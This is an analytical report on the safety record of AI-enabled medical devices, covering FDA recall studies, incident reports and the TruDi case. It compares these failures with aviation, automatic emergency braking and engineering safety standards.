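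Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the share in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. The comparison concerns when recalls happen and doesn't show that AI devices have more of them, although Reuters described it as twice the recall rate of other devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

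### Why so many recalls come early

The 43% is partly a result of short follow-up. Suppose 100 devices have been on sale for five years and another 100 for one year, and each device has a 2% risk of recall every year. The older group will have had about ten recalls, two of them in the first year, and the newer group about two. A third of all recalls will then have come in a device's first year, even though the risk never changed. Most AI devices are recent, so we would expect a large share of their recalls to be early.

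Lee and colleagues also calculated the share of devices that remained free of recalls, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. The last column of the table converts their figures into a yearly risk of recall for devices not yet recalled.

| Time since clearance | Still free of recalls at the end | Risk of a first recall, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
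| Second and third years | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The risk falls by nearly three quarters, which short follow-up alone can't explain. But *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall. It identified 43 recalled devices among 903 authorised by August 2024. A quarter of the recalls came within 263 days of authorisation and another quarter in the next 195 days, so the risk was no higher in the first nine months than in the following six.

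Their statistical model also implies a nearly constant risk. For a typical radiology device with no clinical study and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall is 0.42% within 30 days and 4.91% within a year, almost exactly in proportion to the time. However, the model only allows for a risk that steadily rises, steadily falls or stays level, so it could not show a peak around the first anniversary. The two studies also seem to have matched devices to recalls differently, since Lee's team found 17 more recalled devices in an only slightly longer list.

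If the risk does fall with age, one explanation would be that faults present from the start came to light quickly. Closer scrutiny of new devices would produce the same pattern, because doctors check an unfamiliar product more carefully and manufacturers watch a new launch. The fifth-year figure also comes only from devices cleared before late 2019, while the first-year figure includes many newer ones. If newer devices are riskier, the risk will appear to fall with age even if it stays constant for each device. Old products may also have fewer users left to notice a fault.

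Separating these explanations would require knowing when each fault arose, which neither study reports. A fault that existed at clearance suggests inadequate testing, while one introduced by an update suggests that the manufacturer didn't control its changes well enough. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so any faults fixed only through those updates would be missing from their data.

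### Recalls and clinical testing

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7) of devices with it. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the gap was much smaller. For the typical radiology device, the estimated risk in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped almost completely.

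The type of product may explain part of the raw difference. Manufacturers recalled 12% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2% of those that are software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. However, Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. Such problems may result from poor testing, so adjusting for them could hide some of its real effect. The evidence makes a missing clinical study a reasonable warning sign but doesn't show how many recalls a study would have prevented.

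Differences in how much devices are used could distort all of these comparisons. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too quickly. But the companies may also sell to more hospitals, which would give more people a chance to discover each fault. The study had no usage data to test this.

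### Injury and malfunction reports

The FDA collects reports of individual incidents in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their devices may have caused, as well as any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The reports included 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Two products, a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but according to its table, four devices could account for at most 82%.

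A large number of reports doesn't show that a product is dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these two products may be diligent about reporting, or have many customers. Nobody can calculate a rate from the reports without knowing how many times each product was used. A remote monitoring system for hospital patients had only two reports, but both were about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone.

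It is also hard to tell from the reports whether the AI was at fault. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and according to the reports, neither death was related to the device. Another event, listed as an injury, was a heart scan analysis that missed a patient's disease because a human analyst made a mistake. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true number of AI errors could be lower or higher, because a doctor who sees a wrong result may not know what produced it.

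Manufacturers and users can disagree about the same events. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed. Medtronic has the device data needed to check the reports, but it also has an interest in finding that its monitors worked, and it declined to explain every case fully.

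Missing dates and software versions are the most serious obstacles to measuring a trend over time. The event date is missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Software versions matter because many products change after clearance. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates. If a report doesn't identify the version, a fault in the old software can be attributed to the new version.

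Some errors would not appear in reports even if everyone followed the reporting rules. Babic and colleagues give the example of calibration drift, which is hard to report because no single patient's outcome can prove that a predicted risk of 80% was wrong. Doctors may also ignore a useless program without reporting it.

Reuters' total averages about 290 reports a year, compared with 67 a year in the study by Babic and colleagues. The difference is weak evidence that AI devices have become more dangerous, because the number of authorised devices has doubled since 2022, the two searches used different lists and methods, and neither had data on how often the devices were used.

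### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known device whose safety may have deteriorated is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the product. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

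TruDi had then been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to Reuters. These reports, which the FDA has not confirmed, include injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull, and two other patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

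Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

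The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 24, which is far too large an increase to be chance. But Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and the rate per operation would have stayed the same if surgeons had used TruDi nine times as often. That would be steep growth, though a product usually has few users in its first years.

The injuries are weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. If surgeons performed the same number of operations each year before and after the change, chance would produce a split as uneven as one injury before and ten after only about one time in 45. If the yearly number of operations tripled, chance would produce such a split about one time in three. A moderate increase in use could therefore explain the rise in injuries but not the rise in all reports.

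Unless use grew ninefold, something else must explain part of that increase. The AI is an obvious candidate, but Acclarent may have changed other parts of the software at the same time. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report incidents they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

The type of error doesn't show whether the AI was at fault either. TruDi had to track instruments before it used AI, so a wrong position could come from a fault in the tracking. But if the software mislabelled the anatomy, a surgeon could also misjudge how close an instrument was to an artery. The two strokes are not fully independent evidence because, according to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations. He was a paid consultant for Acclarent at the time.

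Integra is right that an injury report cannot prove what caused the injury. The company could make a stronger case by publishing the number of operations performed with each software version. If hospitals installed the AI version on different dates, researchers could check whether problems increased at each hospital after its update, as the Scottish researchers did when they traced false alarms to the upgrade of each mammography machine. Recordings from the operations might show whether the displayed position was wrong and, if so, which part of the software produced the error.

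### Rules for updates

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again. For AI, this could discourage useful updates, such as a new threshold after a hospital upgrades its scanners. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency completed its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024, according to *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

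For mammography software, a plan could specify how many local cancer cases the manufacturer must collect before it changes the threshold, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. This would make recalibration faster without leaving it entirely to the manufacturer's judgement. However, a routine update would no longer produce a new application, so outsiders could not use one to date the change. Publishing the date of each update would solve this.

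Rules on monitoring are less developed. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA warned that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time" and said manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor it (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). On 30 September 2025, the agency asked the public to comment by 1 December on how to measure performance in use, how to detect drift, what should trigger a response, and how people's interaction with the software affects results (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*).

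The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and proposes no change in policy. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency's plans for 2026 included new frameworks for evaluating performance in use, but searches found no sign that the agency had published them by late 2026. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main research units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Their work included checking whether devices became less accurate over time.

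The European Union requires manufacturers to monitor their medical devices after sale and to report serious incidents. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. When a manufacturer corrects a device, it must send users a safety notice. Ren and colleagues found 179 separate notices about AI devices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout the life of high-risk systems, but that duty did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

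The UK regulator's expert group on drift also wants manufacturers to treat change as a normal part of a device's life. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the group's view that the response should depend on the speed and size of the change, its cause and its effect on patients. A slow change in patients' ages might only need monitoring, whereas a scanner upgrade that triples the patient recall rate needs a new threshold immediately.

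### What regulators publish

None of these rules has yet produced public error rates. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 20 regulatory databases worldwide as they stood in May 2025. Many regulators publish recalls, safety notices or incident reports, but the survey lists none that publishes a device's error rate over time, and searches found no other regulator that does. Most databases don't mark which devices use AI. Singapore restricts its incident database to manufacturers and health professionals, and China and India keep theirs closed to the public. The EU was still building a shared incident database, so each member country kept its own.

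Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on device performance and on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use. If these reports also gave the number of uses for each software version, outsiders could calculate how often users report a problem, just as they can calculate Waymo's crash rate from its mileage.

Data on how often devices are used would still not reveal errors that nobody notices. A missed cancer or a falsely reassuring result from a retinal scan leads to a report only if someone later discovers the mistake and connects it to the software. To measure such errors, manufacturers or hospitals would have to check a random sample of cases regularly, as Aravind's researchers did with retinal photographs, and publish separate results for each period.

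## How the failures differ from those of aircraft and other conventional technology

No regulator publishes the error rate of a medical AI device over time. In commercial aviation, manufacturers, airlines and a United Nations agency publish accident rates every year, and the record goes back to the 1950s. Flying has become much safer over that period, so aviation is a useful standard for judging which failures of AI systems are new and which are familiar problems in a new form.

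### Aviation's safety record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measure the risk of flying as the chance of dying per boarding. The table shows their results, as reported in MIT News' *Study*.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

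Each rate covers only its own period, so a bad early decade doesn't affect the later rates. The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year, which halves it roughly every decade. But from 2018 to 2022, the risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in the safest group. Much of aviation's safety therefore depends on airlines, airports and regulators as well as aircraft.

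Progress may have slowed in recent years. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average accident rate fell from 1.97 per million in 2016 to 1.26 in 2021, then stayed between 1.25 and 1.31. The five-year average fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, has hardly changed since 2019.

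The levelling off in all accidents may partly reflect how accidents are defined. IATA (2026) counts an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and it has not adjusted the threshold for inflation since 2005. Rising repair costs therefore bring milder accidents into the count, which hides some improvement. NHTSA introduced the opposite bias in 2025, when it stopped requiring reports of many minor robotaxi crashes and so lowered the count without any change in safety.

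Repair costs don't affect the count of fatal accidents. There was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. If the risk had kept falling at its historical pace, the later figure would have been about one in 6.5 million. But the observed rate for 2021–2025 is based on only about 31 accidents, and its exact 95% interval runs from one in 3.9 million to one in 8.2 million. Even with over 170 million flights, there were too few fatal accidents to show whether the decline has slowed.

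Single years are an even poorer guide. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2025), the United Nations agency for aviation, reported that accidents rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. The rate then fell to 2.2 in 2025. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* adds that fatal accidents fell from ten to four that year, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

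That crash, of an Air India Boeing 787, is missing from both manufacturers' 2026 statistics because investigators had not yet classified its cause. This is one reason Boeing counts 67 deaths on board in 2025 while IATA counts 394. Aviation's records are far better than any available for medical AI, but comparing their figures still requires checking what each one includes.

### Four generations of jets

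Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations. The first had dials and simple autopilots, and the second had better autopilots. The third added electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings. The fourth uses fly-by-wire, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's commands and normally prevent the aircraft from stalling or banking too steeply.

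The table gives the last ten-year average that Airbus provides for each generation. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

| Generation | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Second | 1964 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Third | 1980 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1988 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

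The figures for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when air traffic control and training were also worse, so improvements in the aircraft don't account for the whole fall. The last two rows are easier to compare because both cover 2016 to 2025, but older aircraft often end up with cargo companies or with airlines in countries where flying is more dangerous.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It places the Boeing 737 MAX, a rival that entered service only in 2017, in the third generation, so that aircraft's two fatal crashes raise the older group's accident rate. Including the missing Air India crash would raise the fourth generation's rate by more than a tenth. That rate implies fewer than ten fatal accidents over the decade, even if the generation had flown as much every year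 as it did in 2025.

The declines in different types of accident are better evidence that the technology itself helped. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal crashes after a loss of control is 91% lower in the fourth generation of aircraft than in the third, while the rate of crashes in which an aircraft runs off the runway is 60% lower. The larger fall is in loss-of-control crashes, which fly-by-wire protection can prevent. If better operators explained the whole improvement, the two rates would probably have fallen by similar amounts. Similarly, the rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 87% between the second generation and the third, which introduced terrain warnings.

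Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which doesn't use these generations, still reports a large improvement. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the rate of all accidents fell by 35% and the rate of fatal accidents by 60%.

### How engineers achieved the fall

Aircraft engineers begin with written requirements for what each system must do. They then ask how each component could fail and what would happen if it did, and trace possible disasters back to the combinations of failures that could cause them. Under American and European rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as fewer than one per billion flight hours.

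To estimate how often components fail, engineers use the failure rate, which is the chance that a part still working at a given age will fail in the next hour. The textbook "bathtub" curve has three stages. The rate is high at first because of manufacturing faults, then low and steady, and finally rises as parts wear out. A common formula for each stage is

failure rate at age t = (k / L) × (t / L)^(k − 1),

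where L sets the time scale and k the shape. The rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 3, for example, doubling the age of a part makes it four times as likely to fail in the next hour.

Real components often have no wear-out stage. In 1978, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines reported that only 4% of the aircraft components they studied followed the full bathtub curve, while 68% had early faults and then a steady failure rate. Replacing such parts on a fixed schedule wastes working parts and can introduce new early faults, so airlines now often inspect components for signs of damage instead.

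Redundancy protects against the failures that remain. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If an aircraft has two and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. But if a share c of failures has a cause that disables both computers, the chance becomes roughly

chance that both fail = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²,

where p is the chance that one fails. With c at just 1%, both fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as with independent failures. Engineers therefore put a great deal of effort into finding shared causes, such as a common power supply or a pipe that runs past both computers.

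When an accident happens anyway, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can legally require every operator of that aircraft type to make a repair or change a procedure. These fixes usually last because the faulty part or instruction is the same on every aircraft of that type, and engineers can check that the new one meets its requirement. Some types of accident have become rare as a result. Fourth-generation jets had no fatal accidents in the last decade caused by loss of control or by flying into terrain.

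The process depends on investigators publishing their findings, but many don't. IATA found that for accidents from 2019 to 2023, countries had completed only 63% of reports in line with international rules. The share ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars is an example closer to the robotaxis. It detects a vehicle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. The best measurements come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and 11 carmakers share data. PARTS matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

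PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that automatic braking prevented 49% of front-to-rear crashes. Each car's mileage was unknown, so the study used crashes that automatic braking is unlikely to affect as a substitute. If cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 of these other crashes, cars with it would do so 51 times.

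The reduction in crashes was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. Out of every 100 crashes that would have happened without the system, the older systems failed to prevent about 54 and the newer ones about 48, which is 11% fewer. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a later analysis of the same data, found that the reduction rose from 44% to 53%, which means 16% fewer unprevented crashes. The rise is statistically significant in both analyses, but most new cars now have the system as standard, so researchers have fewer recent cars without it for comparison.

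Braking for pedestrians works much less well. It reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with no clear improvement in newer cars. Pedestrians are harder to recognise than the back of a car and can step into the road with little warning. The data record only whether a car was built with the feature, and some drivers may have turned it off.

Many newer automatic braking systems use trained image recognition, so the technology isn't purely conventional. But it has improved much as aircraft have, through new models replacing old ones. A 2016 car generally keeps the braking system it was built with, whereas a Waymo receives new software several times a year.

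### Comparing the sources of failure

The table matches each main source of failure in the AI systems with its nearest equivalent in conventional technology.

| AI systems | Conventional technology | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Wear, and operation outside design limits | Of kind where nobody can state the limits |
| Bad inputs | Faulty sensors and poor maintenance | Of degree |
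| Wrong training labels | Errors in requirements or design | Of kind in how engineers trace and correct them |
| Behaviour learned from examples | Code checked against requirements | Of kind |
| Identical software in every copy | Components that fail independently | Of degree, since ordinary software is also identical |
| Complacent or deskilled supervisors | Complacent or deskilled pilots | Of degree |

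### Distribution shift and design limits

A learned model's failure rate can rise with time, as in the last stage of the bathtub curve, even though none of its parts has aged. This can happen through distribution shift, a change in the conditions in which the model is used. A mechanic can measure a crack in a turbine blade and replace the blade, but when a hospital's patients change, the sepsis model may have no fault to find, and reinstalling it would make no difference.

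Failures caused by operating outside design limits are more like those of AI systems. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so a number in the program exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the space reserved for it could hold. This was a distribution shift, although the software had not been trained on data.

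However, engineers could have written down the limit on Ariane's software and compared it with the planned flight. Investigators identified the exact number within weeks. Aircraft have similar limits on speed, altitude and temperature, and instruments warn pilots as they approach some of these limits. Nobody could have written such a limit for the mammography software in Scotland, because a mammogram contains millions of pixels and no single value marks the limit of what the software can handle.

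Conventional technology can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but the lack of stated operating limits is new with AI. Some AI systems do have partial limits. Retinal software can reject blurred photographs, and Waymo restricts its cars to certain roads and weather. But these limits cover only the conditions that engineers thought to list.

### Faulty data

Aircraft computers also depend on data, but redundant sensors help them detect errors. If two airspeed readings agree and a third doesn't, the computers can ignore the third. Most medical software has only one reading of a photograph or blood sample, so it can't make this comparison. The difference is one of degree, since a clinic could take another photograph or repeat the test, and cars often carry several kinds of sensor.

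Wrong labels in training data have no close equivalent in an aircraft. The nearest is an error in a written requirement, but engineers can correct a requirement and find the code that implements it. A wrong label slightly alters many of a neural network's internal numbers during training, and no engineer can go through them and undo its effect. Engineers usually correct the label and retrain the network, which may also change how it handles cases it used to get right.

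### Learned behaviour and written requirements

The largest difference is in how engineers check the software. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires them to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and to account for any code without a requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but about 11 well-chosen tests can be enough.

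Engineers learn very little about a neural network from this kind of testing. The code consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and processing a single photograph can run nearly all of it. What the network does depends on the millions of numbers it learned in training, and engineers have no requirements for those numbers. They can require the network to detect 95% of pedestrians, but they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why they need to train a network. They therefore have to estimate its error rate from examples, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the examples resemble real use.

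Complete requirements don't guarantee safety either, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, partly because Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

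The 737 MAX also shows that repairs in aviation do not always last. After the first crash, the American regulator told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, but a second crash came less than five months later. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

The second repair was more thorough. The new software compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time it detects a possible stall, and can't overpower the pilot. Boeing lists no 737 MAX hull losses through 2025 other than the two crashes. Engineers could state exactly what had been wrong with MCAS and test the correction against a new requirement. Waymo's engineers can require cars to stay out of closed lanes, but they can't list every form a closure takes. This probably helps explain why Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after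 a recall.

### Shared faults

Redundant hardware protects against a broken part because two identical parts rarely break at the same moment. It doesn't protect against a software error, because two copies of a program make the same mistake when they get the same input. Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance unit that ran the same software as the main one, and both units failed within a tenth of a second of each other.

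Engineers sometimes have separate teams write different programs for the same task, as Airbus does for some of its flight control computers. This helps, but the programs can still fail on the same inputs. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to the same specification. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Neural networks trained on similar data are likely to have the same problem.

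Any software can have the same fault in every copy, as MCAS did on every 737 MAX. AI systems differ mainly in degree, because their faults can be harder to predict and their owners often change the software more frequently. In 2025, an update that reached most of Waymo's fleet within weeks made its cars more likely to pass stopped school buses.

The same connection lets a company correct one car's mistake across the whole fleet. Waymo installed its first school bus fix on every car in 12 days. Aircraft manufacturers can also issue urgent repairs, but their largest safety gains come from new designs, which spread slowly. Fourth-generation jets entered service in 1988 and made 59% of all flights 37 years later. Fast updates are a safety advantage if each one is tested well, but are otherwise dangerous.

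In hospitals, the second channel is usually a person. A radiologist and a program that make different mistakes can catch each other's, but only if the radiologist judges the image independently. Automation bias, which the British eye-tracking experiment found in experienced readers, weakens this redundancy. Like a shared power supply, it makes both channels more likely to fail together.

### Pilots and automation

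Pilots had trouble working with automation long before radiologists or Tesla drivers did. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its airspeed probes. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers turned off stall protection, which needs reliable airspeed data.

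The probes were working again within about a minute. By then, one co-pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft soon stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

This crash shows how several safeguards can fail together. The aircraft had three probes, but the same ice affected them all, so having three gave little protection. Fly-by-wire greatly reduces loss-of-control accidents, but some of its protections switched off when the pilots were most confused. European regulators later required airlines to replace most of the probes of this type with another manufacturer's, and airlines expanded their stall-recovery training.

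The pilots of Air France 447 suddenly had to take over a task they had little practice in. They reacted at once, so the accident isn't a simple case of complacency. A simulator study of 16 airline pilots, published by Stephen Casner and colleagues in 2014, helps to explain which skills fade. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map.

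Colonoscopy is a close parallel, except that the evidence for deskilling in doctors is still disputed. Airlines also do more about the problem. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, have to pass regular checks and fly in pairs. A Tesla owner needs only an ordinary driving licence to supervise Full Self-Driving and may have less time to react. An airliner at cruising altitude is usually minutes away from hitting anything, while a car in traffic may be a second or two away.

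### How safety standards are changing

The conventional standards assume that a system is dangerous only when it malfunctions. DO-178C, published in 2011, sets more objectives for aircraft software whose failure would do more harm, up to 71 at the highest level. ISO 26262, first published the same year, does something similar for car electronics. It rates each possible malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm.

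A driverless car can be dangerous even when every component and line of code works as designed. For example, it may enter a kind of roadworks that its software has never learned to recognise. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such weaknesses. It classifies the situations a car may meet by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers use testing to find unknown dangers, then make them safe by changing the design or limiting the car's use.

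Engineers can't count the dangers they haven't discovered, but they can track how many new kinds of failure a fleet encounters per million miles. They expect that rate to fall if their safety process is working. But it can rise when the fleet expands to new roads, even if the software is improving.

Neither standard gives detailed guidance on training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of that gap for cars. Manufacturers that follow it set requirements for the data, look for conditions the data don't cover, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers monitoring after release. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard, and it doesn't set an error rate that every system must achieve.

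Aviation regulators are more cautious. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them under supervision. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on data that it didn't see in training. These data checks replace part of the check against written requirements. They can work well for a narrow task, such as recognising a runway, where engineers can list most of the variations in weather, light and markings, but it is much harder to describe a city street in this way.

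The American regulator's 2024 plan for AI safety distinguishes between a model that stays fixed after training and one that continues to learn in use. A fixed model is easier to approve because engineers have tested the same version that flies. Most AI systems in hospitals and cars are also fixed between updates. The mammography software in Scotland was fixed, but its recall rate still jumped when the images changed. Approving a fixed version removes one source of change, but the manufacturer still has to monitor the others.
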